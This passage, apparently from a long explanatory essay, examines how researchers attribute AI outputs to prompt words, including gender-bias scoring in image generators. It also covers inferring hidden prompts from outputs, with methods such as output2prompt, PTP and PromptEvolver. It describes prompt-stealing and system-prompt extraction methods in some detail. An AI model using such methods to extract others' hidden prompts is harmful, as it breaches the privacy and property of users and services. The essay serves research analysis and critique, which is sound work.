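| a | 13.3% | −0.027 | 2,800 |
| hospital | 0.0% | −0.160 | 41 |

The last column is a standard calculation of sample size, which does not come from the paper. If p and q are the true shares of women with and without the word, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level takes roughly

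n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

images from each of the two prompts.

Lin and colleagues don't state how many images they used, but every share in the table is a whole number of fifteenths, which suggests 15 per word. The original 16.0% would fit 4 images out of 25. With those sample sizes, the effect of "doctor" is 37 points with a 95% margin of about 29 either way, so the direction is probably right but the size is very uncertain. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for testing six words. The zero for "hospital" is even weaker evidence. If replacing the word made no difference and women stayed at 16%, a set of 15 images would contain no women about 7% of the time. The scores for "a", "at" and "the" each amount to less than one image.

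Lin and colleagues prove that the chance of a large error falls exponentially as the number of images grows, but this is not much help with only 15 images. The inequality behind the proof guarantees a single share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, only when there are at least about 185 images. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo, reports that success rates level off after about 15 images per prompt. But any running average changes less as images are added, even if it is not close to the true value. With 15 images and a true share of 50%, the 95% margin of error is still 25 percentage points either way.

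The scores depend on which substitute words BERT produces, and generating more images would not fix that. One of BERT's replacements for "respected" was "female". If "a female doctor at the hospital" was among the 15 prompts and produced a woman, leaving that prompt out would cut the score for "respected" from 0.107 to 0.054. The score for "doctor" likewise depends on whether BERT replaces it with "surgeon" or "nurse".

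The same study scored 150 prompts built from six adjectives, five kinds of person and five places. On average, "nurse", "caring" and "salon" pushed the images toward women, and "scientist", "confident" and "rational" pushed them toward men. Each average covers 25 or 30 prompts, so it is steadier than a score from the doctor prompt. However, a word's effect in any one prompt may differ from its average.

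### When no single word makes a difference

For the prompt "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", every image showed a man, and replacing any one word still gave only men, so every word scored zero. The remaining words were enough to produce images of men, much as either sentence about the M54 was enough to keep the answer about the closed road.

Lin and colleagues then replaced words two at a time and gave each word a score modelled on the Shapley value. With seven words, and P standing for the share of men when the listed words are replaced, it is

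score(i) = [P(none) − P(i)] + (1/6) Σⱼ [P(j) − P(i, j)]

Now "ceo" and "company" had the largest scores. For example, suppose that replacing both words lowered the share of men to 70% and every other replacement left it at 100%. Each of the two words would score 0.30/6 = 0.05. A user would learn more from the 30-point drop caused by replacing both words. Testing all 21 pairs as well as the seven single words would also take many images, 2,800 at 100 per altered prompt.

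A score of zero can also mean that the generator ignored the word. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and also drew a man in every sampled image for "a woman mover". Deleting "woman" would therefore change nothing. Deleting "man" from "a man mover" would presumably change nothing either, because the model draws men anyway. Both words would score zero, even though only the images for "a man mover" match the prompt. Checking whether the image shows what the word describes distinguishes the two cases.

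### Errors in the detector

Lin and colleagues compared CLIP with DeepFace, a face-analysis program, on 140 people cropped from images for the doctor prompt and its variants. Measured against DeepFace's labels, CLIP's precision for women was 0.36. DeepFace labeled 13 of the people (9%) as women, while CLIP labeled about 33 (24%). That gap is larger than four of the six scores in the table. Lin and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that CLIP is largely unbiased. That is hard to accept, and without human labels the comparison can't show which program was more accurate.

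For *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people label the subject's sex in 6,000 images from Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. In 12.48% of the images, people could not tell, because the image showed nobody, several people or a hidden face. CLIP labelled those images anyway. A stricter version, which keeps only confident labels, was correct on 98% of the images it kept but discarded about four fifths of the images that people could label. This version overstated one model's bias by 26.95%.

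Errors on single prompts matter more for attribution, since a word's score compares two prompts. Lyu and colleagues measured these errors on a scale from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men), so halving their figures gives the error in the share of women. On average, that error was 5 to 7.5 percentage points for plain CLIP, 22 to 26 for the strict version, and 2 to 4 for their own detector, which removes images without one clear face before applying CLIP. An error that is the same for both prompts cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. But replacing "doctor" may well change how often the generator draws a crowd or someone's back, in which case the errors differ too.

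Detectors can be very accurate on easier material. In a small test on generated images of doctors, *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) found that CLIP predicted gender almost as accurately as human annotators. Accuracy also depends on the feature. The detector in *FailureAtlas* agreed with people on 96% of objects but 86% of attributes. Some features are barely visible in an image. When Dai and colleagues used two vision-language models to classify images by nationality, disability, sexual orientation or socioeconomic status, both returned "neither" for more than 70% of the images whose prompts left the attribute open. It is better to check a sample by hand before trusting any published accuracy figure.

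### One added word in newer models

Adding a word to a complete prompt avoids broken grammar and odd substitutes. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models for portraits of hospital staff, with or without a word such as "corporate" or "beautiful" before "portrait". They made 100 images per prompt and labelled all 15,000 by hand, so small samples and errors by an automated detector are not serious concerns.

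Adding "corporate" to the prompt raised the share of men in FLUX.1-dev's portraits of surgeons from 17% to 67%, an increase of 50 points, give or take about 12. Qwen-Image drew only male surgeons whatever the added word, and all six models drew only female nurses. Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" tends to favour men, but in their counts the effect varies by model. For hospital directors, the word raised the share of men from 20% to 41% in FLUX and lowered it from 72% to 25% in HiDream-I1-dev. A word's score for one generator therefore does not apply to another.

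A word's effect can also depend on whether it matches or opposes the model's default. Dai and colleagues wrote 1,831 scenes in three versions: one that left an attribute open, one that specified the stereotype and one that specified its opposite. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's images for the open version showed the stereotype, the model followed the prompt 97% of the time when it specified the stereotype and 54% when it specified the opposite. In Stable Diffusion 3, too, the gap grew as the default got stronger. The researchers had kept only scenes where Qwen-Image tended to show the stereotype, so these rates don't apply to ordinary prompts.

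### Scoring the words of an editing instruction

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies gSMILE to three models that edit an existing image according to a written instruction. The method does not require choosing an image feature. The steps are the same as for text prompts, including the weighted linear fit that scores the words, except that the model edits the same image under each shortened instruction, and the Wasserstein distances compare embeddings of the edited images from DINOv2, a vision model. For a street scene and the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", "snowing" scored highest. The edited images show why, since "to make snowing" still produced snow, while "Transform the to it" did not.

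The filtering step before the fit is doubtful. The method resamples the embeddings to estimate a p-value for each distance, then discards the shortened instructions whose effect could be noise. But if removing "the" barely changes the edit, the fit needs that result to give "the" a low score.

| Model | Accuracy, ten instructions | Accuracy, ten images | Stability | Fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
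| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

To measure accuracy, Dehghani marked the keywords in advance, as in the tests on text prompts. Accuracy is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing would give 0.5. If "snowing" had no effect on the image from Diffusers-Inpaint, a correct explanation would give the word a low score, but the test would count that as an error. Stability is the same overlap measure as for text, here with "###" added to the instruction.

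Fidelity, or R², is the share of the variation in distances that the linear fit explains. For Instruct-Pix2Pix, it was 0.78 with 32 shortened instructions about snow, 0.72 with 64, 0.68 with 128 and 0.51 with 256. A fit with eight parameters can look better than it is on 32 data points, so the figures for the smaller samples may be too high. Seven words have only 128 subsets, so the largest sample must contain repeats. Even a high R² may depend on one word. If the edited images fall into a snowy group and a snowless group, "snowing" alone explains most of the variation, and the other words' scores remain almost untested.

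The method as described makes one edit per instruction and doesn't average over seeds. Running sixty shortened instructions through Instruct-Pix2Pix took about 20 minutes, so running each with twenty seeds would take nearly seven hours.

### Where and how the word acted

Dehghani acknowledges that dropping one word can change the output far more than the change in meaning would suggest, which undermines a linear fit. Replacing a word can also rearrange the whole image. If "university" replaces "hospital", the room, the clothes and the number of people may all change along with the sex of the doctor. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) changes a word for one attribute, such as gender, and uses a visual question-answering model to check whether age or ethnicity shifted too. A score for one feature misses these other changes, and gSMILE's distance doesn't separate them from the change in that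 feature.

Neither kind of score shows where in the image a word had its effect. Dehghani's heatmaps colour the words of the instruction, and the method computes only one distance for the whole image, although Dehghani writes that the heatmaps show which regions each word affected. Since every edit starts from the same image, comparing the edits region by region could locate each word's effect.

Finding out how a word in the prompt affected the image requires access to the model's internals. Image generators often pad a short prompt to a fixed length with filler tokens. *Padding Tone* (2025) used access to FLUX's internals to generate images from different parts of the encoded prompt, and found a case where the "cozy" look came only from the filler tokens. Without that access, deleting "cozy" from the prompt could show that the word matters, but not that it affects the image through the filler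 tokens.

Vandewiele and colleagues avoided closed services because these services add hidden text to the prompt, which would affect a word's score. Dai and colleagues tested GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, but only with prompts that didn't specify the attribute. Both models tended to produce stereotypical images, and Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests. The effects of added or replaced words described here all come from models whose weights anyone can download.

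## Inferring a generating process from the output alone

Someone who finds the "motorway" summary on a website may not have the prompt or a model to query. Without these, they cannot change the input and see how the output changes, so they have to infer from the summary alone a process that could have produced it.

Scientists call this kind of task an inverse problem. It starts from observed effects and looks for their causes, as when geophysicists estimate the density of the Earth's interior from measurements of its gravity. A forward problem starts with the causes and calculates the effects. For a generator G, the forward process is

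output = G(prompt, random seed, settings, weights)

The prompt here includes any system prompt and retrieved documents, the settings include the temperature, and the weights determine which model is running. An observer might try to recover any of these, or just one fact about them, such as whether the prompt mentioned foreign readers. The observer may also have to consider whether a person edited the text afterwards, which the formula leaves out.

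### Why the problem is ill-posed

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes only slightly when the data change slightly. The problem of inferring a generating process from a text or image alone can violate all three.

An artifact may never have had a prompt to recover. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) present a program that searches for a prompt whose images resemble a given picture. They tested it on five image collections, several of which consist of ordinary photographs. The program always returns the best prompt it finds, so it returned one for each photograph too. *PROVE* (2026) warns that people can use such methods to copy copyrighted images that no AI made. Always returning a prompt suits a program meant to reproduce pictures, but a user who wants to know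 where a picture came from gets no warning when it never had a prompt.

Different prompts can lead to the same output, so the output alone can't establish which prompt was used. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer prompts from a language model's answers. Given one answer about finding out competitors' prices, it produced seven different prompts. One matched the original word for word, but nothing in the answer identified it as the original.

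An inference is unstable when a trivial difference in the output changes the cause it identifies. In the Feynman experiment, rounding alone determined whether the model wrote "Queens, New York" or "New York City". An observer who took the shorter phrase as a sign that the user had asked for brevity would be attributing an effect of rounding to the prompt.

### The preimage

The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that would produce it, or something close enough. Suhail and colleagues define it for a response y from a language model f as

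X_y = { x ∈ V* | S(P_f(· | x), y) ≤ ε }

V* is the set of all finite sequences of tokens, P_f(· | x) is the model's probability distribution over responses to prompt x, and ε is the tolerance. S works as a distance, since a prompt qualifies when S is small, though the paper calls it a similarity measure. S could be the average distance in meaning between y and the model's responses to x.

The definition needs a tolerance, ε, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. Unless the software cuts off the improbable tokens, almost any prompt could in principle produce any text. If ε is too small, the set excludes even the true prompt, because its responses vary.

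A simple count suggests how large a preimage can be. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the models that Suhail and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁵⁵ prompts of 30 tokens but only about 10⁵² answers of ten tokens. If the model always took the most probable token and stopped after ten, an average of more than 10¹⁰³ of these prompts would produce each possible answer. Nearly all of them would be gibberish that nobody would type. That is a good reason to ignore them, but it comes from knowledge about people, not from the output.

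### Weighing candidate causes

Bayes' rule combines that kind of knowledge with the evidence of the output:

P(cause | output) = P(output | cause) × P(cause) / P(output)

P(cause) is the prior, the probability of the cause before anyone looks at the output. P(output | cause) is the likelihood, the probability that this cause would yield this output. P(output) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every possible cause. It is the same for all causes, so it cancels when an observer compares two of them.

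Suppose prompt A is "Summarise this report for readers abroad" and prompt B is "Summarise this report". Of every thousand requests the service receives, one is A and ten are B.

| Prompt | Likelihood | Prior | Likelihood × prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Prompt A is twice as likely as prompt B to produce this summary, but people send B ten times as often, so B is five times as likely to be the cause.

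Prompt B may still be wrong. Suppose all the other possible prompts together contribute 0.00048 to P(output), bringing it to 0.0006. Then B has a probability of about 17% and A about 3%. The remaining 80% belongs to prompts the observer has not considered.

Likelihoods are hard to get in practice. An observer who has token probabilities can multiply them to find the probability of the whole text, but one who has only the text would have to run each candidate prompt many times and count how often the summary came back. Unless the summary is very short, it might never come back in the same words, so most methods instead measure how similar the new outputs are to the original.

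### Where priors come from

Records of what people type, such as ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with GPT models, are an obvious source for estimating a prompt's prior probability. The prior also depends on the setting, so prompt A would deserve a higher one if the summary appeared on a site for tourists.

A model trained to infer prompts picks up a prior from its training data. Suhail and colleagues see this as a flaw, because such a model may predict prompts that are common in its dataset instead of inverting the generator. They trained theirs from scratch on text from the target model, with one sequence starting from each token in the vocabulary. They reversed the order of the tokens, so the inverse model learned to predict earlier tokens from later ones. It still has a prior, because its training sequences start with an obscure symbol as often as with "How", and they then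 trained it further on 400 ShareGPT prompts of roughly 25 to 30 tokens. A prior isn't necessarily a flaw, since what people usually type is relevant evidence when the question is what a person typed.

An explainer's habits can act as a prior that nobody chose. Buchnick and colleagues start their search by asking a vision-language model, which reads images and writes text, to examine the camera angle, lighting and style, among other things, and write prompts of about 50 to 60 words. If the user typed "woman with a bracelet", the search is very unlikely to propose those four words. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, keep separate lists of tags for medium, style, lighting and quality. Their program picks the best matches from every list, including lighting, even if the user never mentioned lighting, and a language model works them into the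 prompt. A prompt that a method never proposes has, in effect, a prior of zero. People have the same problem, since a photographer guessing at a prompt may think of lenses the user had never heard of.

### The regeneration test

An observer who has a candidate prompt and access to the generator can feed the prompt back in and compare the new outputs with the original. Buchnick and colleagues use this test to guide their search. For each candidate prompt p, they generate K images and average their similarity s to the target image I:

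f(p) = (1/K) Σₖ s(I, Îₖ)

A high score shows that the prompt is enough to make this generator, with these settings, produce outputs like the original. It doesn't show that anyone used the prompt, since a prompt can also score well for a photograph that no prompt produced.

The test also tends to give higher scores to detailed prompts than to likely ones. Buchnick and colleagues say that their prompts are wordier than ordinary captions because they must specify the details of the picture, and they cite the number of layers in a bracelet as a detail their method captures well. If the user asked only for a bracelet, the number of layers came from random noise or the model's tendencies, and the inferred prompt would include a detail the user never asked for. In the example of the two summaries, a score based on similarity alone would rank A higher because the score leaves out the prior.

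Liu and colleagues infer both the prompt and the starting noise. They recover the noise by running the diffusion process backwards from the finished image, which requires access to the model's internals. Their program does this without using any prompt, and the noise alone then regenerates the image up to a reconstruction error. A close match from the inferred prompt and noise together is therefore weak evidence for the prompt, since much of the match may come from the noise. Running the prompt with fresh noise would test it better.

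But even the true prompt can fail with fresh noise. Liu and colleagues show that images from a single prompt vary considerably in their similarity to the target when only the seed changes. Requiring identical wording would be an even worse test for text, since even the true prompt in the Feynman experiment would usually have failed it. The observer therefore needs a baseline like the one Rauba and colleagues use, which is the variation among outputs of a single prompt. If a candidate's outputs typically score 0.8 against each other, then a score of 0.8 against the original is as good as the candidate could get, while a score of 0.5 counts against it.

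An overall similarity score can also miss the feature that needs explaining. In one test by Suhail and colleagues, the original prompt was about how to contact competitors to find out their pricing strategies, and GPT-4o's answer included a warning that asking them directly might break antitrust law. The inferred prompt was about pricing trends and ways to gain market share, and GPT-4o's answer to it covered dynamic pricing and product differentiation, with no legal warning. Suhail and colleagues judge that the inferred prompt captured the original's context and intent. But it wouldn't help someone find out why the first answer mentioned antitrust law, because it leaves out the request that presumably prompted the warning.

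### Lost information and repeated outputs

Some facts about the prompt leave no trace in the output. If a system prompt forbids discussion of football, a summary about human remains beside a road will probably look the same with or without that rule. No analysis of the summary can then recover the rule, because processing data cannot add information about its source. Information theorists express this as an inequality, in which I measures how much one thing reveals about another:

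I(prompt; guess) ≤ I(prompt; output)

The guess depends on the prompt only through the output, so a better method can use more of the information in the output but cannot recover more about the prompt than the output contains. Much of this information is lost when the generator turns its internal numbers into words. Suhail and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nikolaou and others suggesting that a language model's activations determine its input exactly, but someone with only the text does not have those activations.

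Collecting more outputs from the same hidden prompt raises the limit. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) separates two situations. Someone trying to recover another user's prompt may see a single output, but someone trying to recover a service's system prompt can keep sending questions and collect many. If the outputs are independent draws, their likelihoods multiply. For prompts A and B, with n outputs that are each twice as probable under A, the odds are

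P(A | outputs) / P(B | outputs) = (0.001 / 0.01) × 2ⁿ

After one output, the odds of A over B are 0.2, so B is still five times as probable. After four, the odds are 1.6, which slightly favours A. After ten, they are about 102, so the evidence far outweighs the prior. Suhail and colleagues report that an earlier method, Output-to-Prompt, needs about 64 outputs per prompt, while their own needs one. A method that uses a single output has to rely more on its prior.

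Extra outputs help only if they can distinguish between the candidates. Repeating one question at temperature zero may return nearly the same text each time. Asking the service to summarise reports about other roads would be more useful, because an instruction to write for readers abroad should affect those summaries too. If two prompts give every output the same probability, no amount of output can show which one was used. In the tests by Vandewiele and colleagues, Qwen-Image drew only male surgeons whatever word they added, so a hundred such pictures could not show whether the prompt contained the word "male".

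### Inference to the best explanation

Observers rarely have numbers for all these quantities. They usually think of a few possible causes and accept the one that would best explain what they see. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who finds breadcrumbs, jam and an empty milk carton in the kitchen one morning and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, but that explanation seems contrived.

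Under the textbook rule, given evidence E and candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, one should infer that whichever candidate best explains E is true. "Best" is usually judged by qualities such as simplicity, generality and fit with existing knowledge. New information can overturn the conclusion even if all the old evidence stands. For example, a simple request for a summary may best explain the word "motorway" until the observer learns that the website's owner writes for tourists.

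Bas van Fraassen objected that the best candidate may be "the best of a bad lot". The rule compares only the explanations that someone has thought of, which may not include the true one. In the Bayesian example, 80% of the probability lay outside the two prompts being compared. The search by Buchnick and colleagues evaluates 60 prompts, all written by one vision-language model and tested on one image generator. Picking the best of the 60 gives no reason to think that the true prompt is among them, or that a prompt was used at all.

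Philosophers disagree about how much damage the objection does. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* distinguishes replies that accept the need to reformulate the rule from replies that reject the objection as fallacious or misguided. Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots* (2024) reformulates the rule so that people may use it only once they have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which usually means late in an inquiry. It is sensible to ask the same of anyone explaining an artifact. Before comparing prompts, they should have some reason to rule out a human editor, a different model and, for a picture, a camera.

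### Dennett on reading artifacts

Archaeologists have long inferred the purpose of objects whose makers left no explanation. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that they do this the same way people interpret texts, other people's actions and the features of organisms. In each case, the interpreter assumes the thing is well designed for something and works out what that could be.

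One of Dennett's examples is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. It was almost certainly a model of the planets' motions. The evidence is that it would have worked well as one, since the periods of its wheels match what astronomers of the time knew. Another example is the cerce, a device medieval builders used in making cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable support. John Fitchen concluded that it was only an adjustable template, because a support of that kind would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have.

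Fitchen's argument also applies well to generated text. If the hidden prompt was to write a summary that readers abroad could follow, the summary should also explain or replace other local names. If it keeps "the A5" and "Staffs" without explanation, that counts against the hypothesis, much as the smooth vaults counted against the proposed support.

In a 1995 book, Dennett describes such reasoning as reverse engineering, or reconstructing the original engineers' reasons. In the 1990 essay, however, he treats an inventor as "just another user", whose intentions do not settle what an object is for. An old flat iron, for example, can be a good doorstop. Dennett also accepts a limit on what such reasoning can establish about the past. He writes that the theory of natural selection has "only the power to prove how it could have been". If Martian biologists were given a laying hen, a Pekingese,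 a barn swallow and a cheetah and had to say which ones breeders had shaped, they might think the swallow was a pet because it likes nest sites built by carpenters.

Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen raised the main objection in 2008, and *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) sets it out. It concerns some Babylonian vessels whose iron and copper allow them to work as electric cells. Reasoning from what the vessels would be good at suggests that they were batteries. A rival view is that they held sacred scrolls and that their makers believed these metals protected against divine terror. Only someone who considers the makers' beliefs can argue for that explanation. Vaesen and van Amerongen also cite psychological experiments in which people relied on designers' intentions when deciding what an object was for.

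In response, Vermaas and colleagues split Dennett's method into explaining what an object does and explaining what people intended it to do. An investigator can say that a light switch functioned as a detonator in a gas explosion without supposing that anyone designed it to do so. But an archaeologist who asks what the Babylonians made the vessels for needs evidence about the Babylonians' purposes. The same distinction applies to the summary. An observer can establish from the text that "motorway" may help readers who have never heard of the M54. Whether anyone asked for such help is a question about the past, and a saved prompt or a server log would be much better evidence for it than the usefulness of the word.

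## Recovering a prompt from text or from an image

If nobody saved the prompt behind the "motorway" summary, a program can still propose one through prompt inversion, which means inferring a prompt that could have produced a given output. Researchers often test prompt inversion on outputs whose prompts they know, so they can compare the recovered prompt with what the user typed as well as run the regeneration test. A method can do well on one check and badly on the other.

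### Training a model on prompts and their outputs

The most direct approach is to run many known prompts, collect the outputs and train a second model to work back from outputs to prompts. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, did this with output2prompt, a method that needs only text. They took 30,000 prompts from a collection of instructions and sampled 64 outputs for each. They then trained T5, a small pretrained model that reads one text and writes another, to maximise

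p(x | y₁, …, y₆₄)

where x is the prompt and y₁ to y₆₄ are its outputs.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about which resource is nonrenewable, and a second output reveals more about it. One answer from Llama-2 only names coal, but another begins "Of the options given", which shows that the prompt contained a list. Reading 64 outputs at once takes a lot of computation, however, because T5 normally compares every token with every other token. Zhang and colleagues have T5 encode each output separately and combine the results only when it writes the prompt. For 64 outputs of 64 tokens each, this reduces the comparisons from 4,096², or about 17 million, to 64 × 64², or about 262,000.

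On 1,000 other prompts from the same collection, output2prompt recovered 41.0% word for word from the outputs of Llama-2 7B and 21.1% from those of its chat version. The average embedding similarity between recovered and original prompts was 96.7 out of 100 in both cases, so that measure did not reflect the difference. For the chat version, increasing the number of outputs from 64 to 256 raised BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, only from 56.8 to 57.7. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.5 to 1 reduced BLEU to 45.0, presumably because the outputs became more alike.

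The method does much worse with a single output. When *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* tested it that way on Llama-2 7B Chat, the method recovered an average of 3.99% of prompts exactly across eight datasets. The prompts differed from those in the original test, so the number of outputs may not explain the whole drop. The paper also tested the method on long system prompts, using outputs from eight ordinary queries for each. The method recovered none exactly, though its reconstructions had an average embedding similarity of 91.4 to the originals. The paper's own method, Inv²A, needs the target model's weights because it uses that model to write the prompt.

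### Running a language model backward

Suhail and colleagues call their single-output method Previous-Token Prediction (PTP), since the inverse model works from the end of a text to its beginning.

Suppose the target model has written "Which road is closed? The M54". The software reverses the order of the tokens, shown here as whole words for simplicity, to get "M54 The ? closed is road Which". The inverse model learns to continue such sequences from left to right. Later, someone has only the answer, "The M54". The software reverses it to "M54 The", the inverse model continues with "? closed is road Which", and the software reverses that continuation to give the question.

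The target model writes one 256-token training text for each token in its vocabulary, which comes to about 38 million tokens for Qwen3-0.6B. For each reversed text ỹ, the software adjusts the inverse model to minimise

−Σₜ log P(ỹₜ | ỹ₁, …, ỹₜ₋₁)

which is the usual training objective for a language model. Each pass through the vocabulary uses newly sampled texts, so the inverse model sees many continuations of every token. One pass takes about an hour on a single A100 graphics processor.

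In the further training on ShareGPT prompts, the software joins each prompt to the target model's response and reverses the whole sequence. Training on those 400 prompts alone failed, so the synthetic texts do most of the work. To recover a prompt x from a response y, the inverse model then generates the reversed prompt x̃ one token at a time:

P(x̃ | ỹ) = Πₜ P(x̃ₜ | ỹ, x̃₁, …, x̃ₜ₋₁)

Taking the most probable token each time gives one prompt, while sampling gives several.

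In one example, a user asked for steps to create a Pinterest advertising campaign for the Semilac brand. The inverse model recovered that sentence word for word but added a second question about making the campaign effective. In another, the user asked why option expiry affects share prices and how to build a simple trading strategy from it "with code". The recovered prompt included the topic but omitted the request for code, so it could not explain why an answer contained a program.

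### One test with several verdicts

Suhail and colleagues compared PTP with output2prompt and reverse prompt engineering on 100 ShareGPT prompts, using responses from the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B. They tested three versions of output2prompt, each trained on different data. Reverse prompt engineering, a 2025 method by Li and Klabjan, requires no training. It asks a language model to suggest prompts that could have led to the response, then improves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates.

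| Method | Prompt: exact | Prompt: embedding | Response: Token F1 | Response: ROUGE-L | Response: embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 64.8 | 86.1 | 61.1 | 71.4 | 88.1 |
| output2prompt (best version) | 25.4 | 89.4 | 19.3 | 64.2 | 86.2 |
| Reverse prompt engineering | 0.6 | 65.3 | 1.5 | 34.4 | 88.8 |

The response columns compare the original response with the one the recovered prompt produced. Token F1 measures how many tokens two texts share. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. All scores have a maximum of 100.

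The last row is the most informative. Reverse prompt engineering almost never recovered the user's wording, and its prompts were not close in meaning either. Yet its prompts led to responses as close to the originals as PTP's did, measured by embedding similarity. This may be because the search rewards any prompt that reproduces the response, including one that states what the response should contain. For example, "Tell me that the M54 is closed" would reproduce the answer about the closed road, but the user had asked which road was closed. Someone who wants a similar answer could use either method, but reverse prompt engineering would mislead anyone trying to learn what the user typed.

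The measures of wording give a different result for the same responses, with 61.1 against 1.5 on Token F1 and 71.4 against 34.4 on ROUGE-L. The two measures are hard to reconcile. A count of shared tokens in any order should not be far below a count that requires the same order, but reverse prompt engineering scores 1.5 on Token F1 and 34.4 on ROUGE-L. The prompt scores have a similar problem. Suhail and colleagues define an exact match as a prompt identical to the original, which would have a Token F1 of 100, so the average Token F1 cannot be lower than the percentage of exact matches. Yet PTP has an average Token F1 of 63.6 and an exact-match score of 64.8, and Token F1 is also below the exact-match score for every other method in the comparison.

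Both oddities would make sense if the software compared the texts position by position, because one extra word at the start could then reduce a nearly identical text's score to almost zero. Either way, 64.8 is not the percentage of prompts that PTP recovered whole. The paper's histograms show a large group of prompts with nearly perfect scores, though, so PTP often came very close. ROUGE-L is probably the better measure of how much the wording of the responses differed.

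Output2prompt also did better than its exact score suggests. Its best version beat PTP on prompt embedding similarity and on ROUGE-L, where it scored 69.9 to PTP's 67.0. When Suhail and colleagues describe the comparison, they don't say how many outputs per prompt output2prompt received. When they rebuilt it on the Qwen network that PTP uses, its exact score fell to between 4 and 16, depending on the training data. They conclude that PTP's advantage comes from its training method, not its network. But the swap also removed the pretrained T5 model that output2prompt relies on, so it put output2prompt at a disadvantage as well as giving both methods the same network.

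### Small models and short prompts

The test used a very small model and short prompts, and longer prompts have more details to recover. Suhail and colleagues had also trained the inverse model on 400 prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. When they instead trained it on 30,000 prompts from a different collection, BLEU on the ShareGPT prompts fell from 63.1 to 25.8.

The exact score fell to 17 for responses from Llama-2 7B Chat, which splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, but embedding similarity stayed at 84. Suhail and colleagues used the inverse model trained on Qwen for GPT-4o's responses. They report much worse recovery of exact tokens, but BERT F1, a measure like BERTScore, was 82.3, slightly higher than the 80.7 for Qwen's own responses. Because BERT F1 can rise when the recovered wording is much worse, it can't show that the recovered prompt contains the request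 someone is trying to explain.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked whether it was appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors, and the model answered that it could be in certain contexts. The recovered prompt asks about market difficulties for a product that is "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". Suhail and colleagues write that the response to this prompt aligns closely with the original. That response does discuss pricing and business goals, but the recovered prompt leaves out the question about coordinating prices.

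The two studies also differ on which models are easier to invert. Zhang and colleagues recovered more prompts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than from its chat version, and interpreted this as a sign that the base model's outputs reveal more about the prompt. Suhail and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen, with exact scores of 35.1 for the base model and 64.8 for the chat model. Chat models often restate a request before answering it, which would make the prompt easier to recover. But the studies used different models, prompts and numbers of outputs, so neither result reliably predicts how easy a new model will be to invert.

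Commercial services present further obstacles. PTP requires at least 150,000 queries for one pass through the vocabulary of a model like Qwen, and exact recovery depends on having the target's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Each training text also continues from a single token with no instructions, and a chat service that treats every input as a user's message may not produce such text.

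### Searching for the prompt behind an image

People sell prompts for image generators on online marketplaces and advertise them with sample images. Someone who could work out the prompt from the sample would not need to buy it. Shen, Qu and colleagues describe *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* as the first study of this threat. Their program used a captioning model to name the image's subject and a separate detector to find style words.

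Newer methods rely on general vision-language models. PromptEvolver, the search program by Buchnick and colleagues, looks for the prompt p* whose images are on average most similar to the target image I:

p* = argmaxₚ E[s(I, Î)]

E averages the similarity s between the target and a generated image Î over the generator's random choices. The regeneration test estimates this average from a sample of images, here three per prompt, so the program needs only black-box access to the generator.

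The vision-language model Qwen3-VL starts the search by writing ten prompts based on the target. To make a new prompt, the program selects two of these, each time drawing two at random and keeping the one with the better score. Qwen3-VL then combines the pair, keeping what they agree on and checking each disagreement against the target, such as whether a person stands on the left or in the centre. One time in ten, it also corrects or adds one to three details. The generator, FLUX.2-klein-4B, makes three images from the new prompt. Once there are ten new prompts, the program keeps the best ten of the twenty and starts another round. After five rounds, it has tried 60 prompts and made up to 180 images, which takes about six minutes per target.

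Buchnick and colleagues compared PromptEvolver with four older methods and a simple baseline in which Qwen3-VL writes all 60 prompts at once and the program picks the best. The table gives the similarity between the target and the new images, as measured by CLIP. The PromptEvolver scores are for the version that used a CLIP model to guide its search. The last column comes from a separate study in which 94 people saw a target with one image from each approach and chose the closer match.

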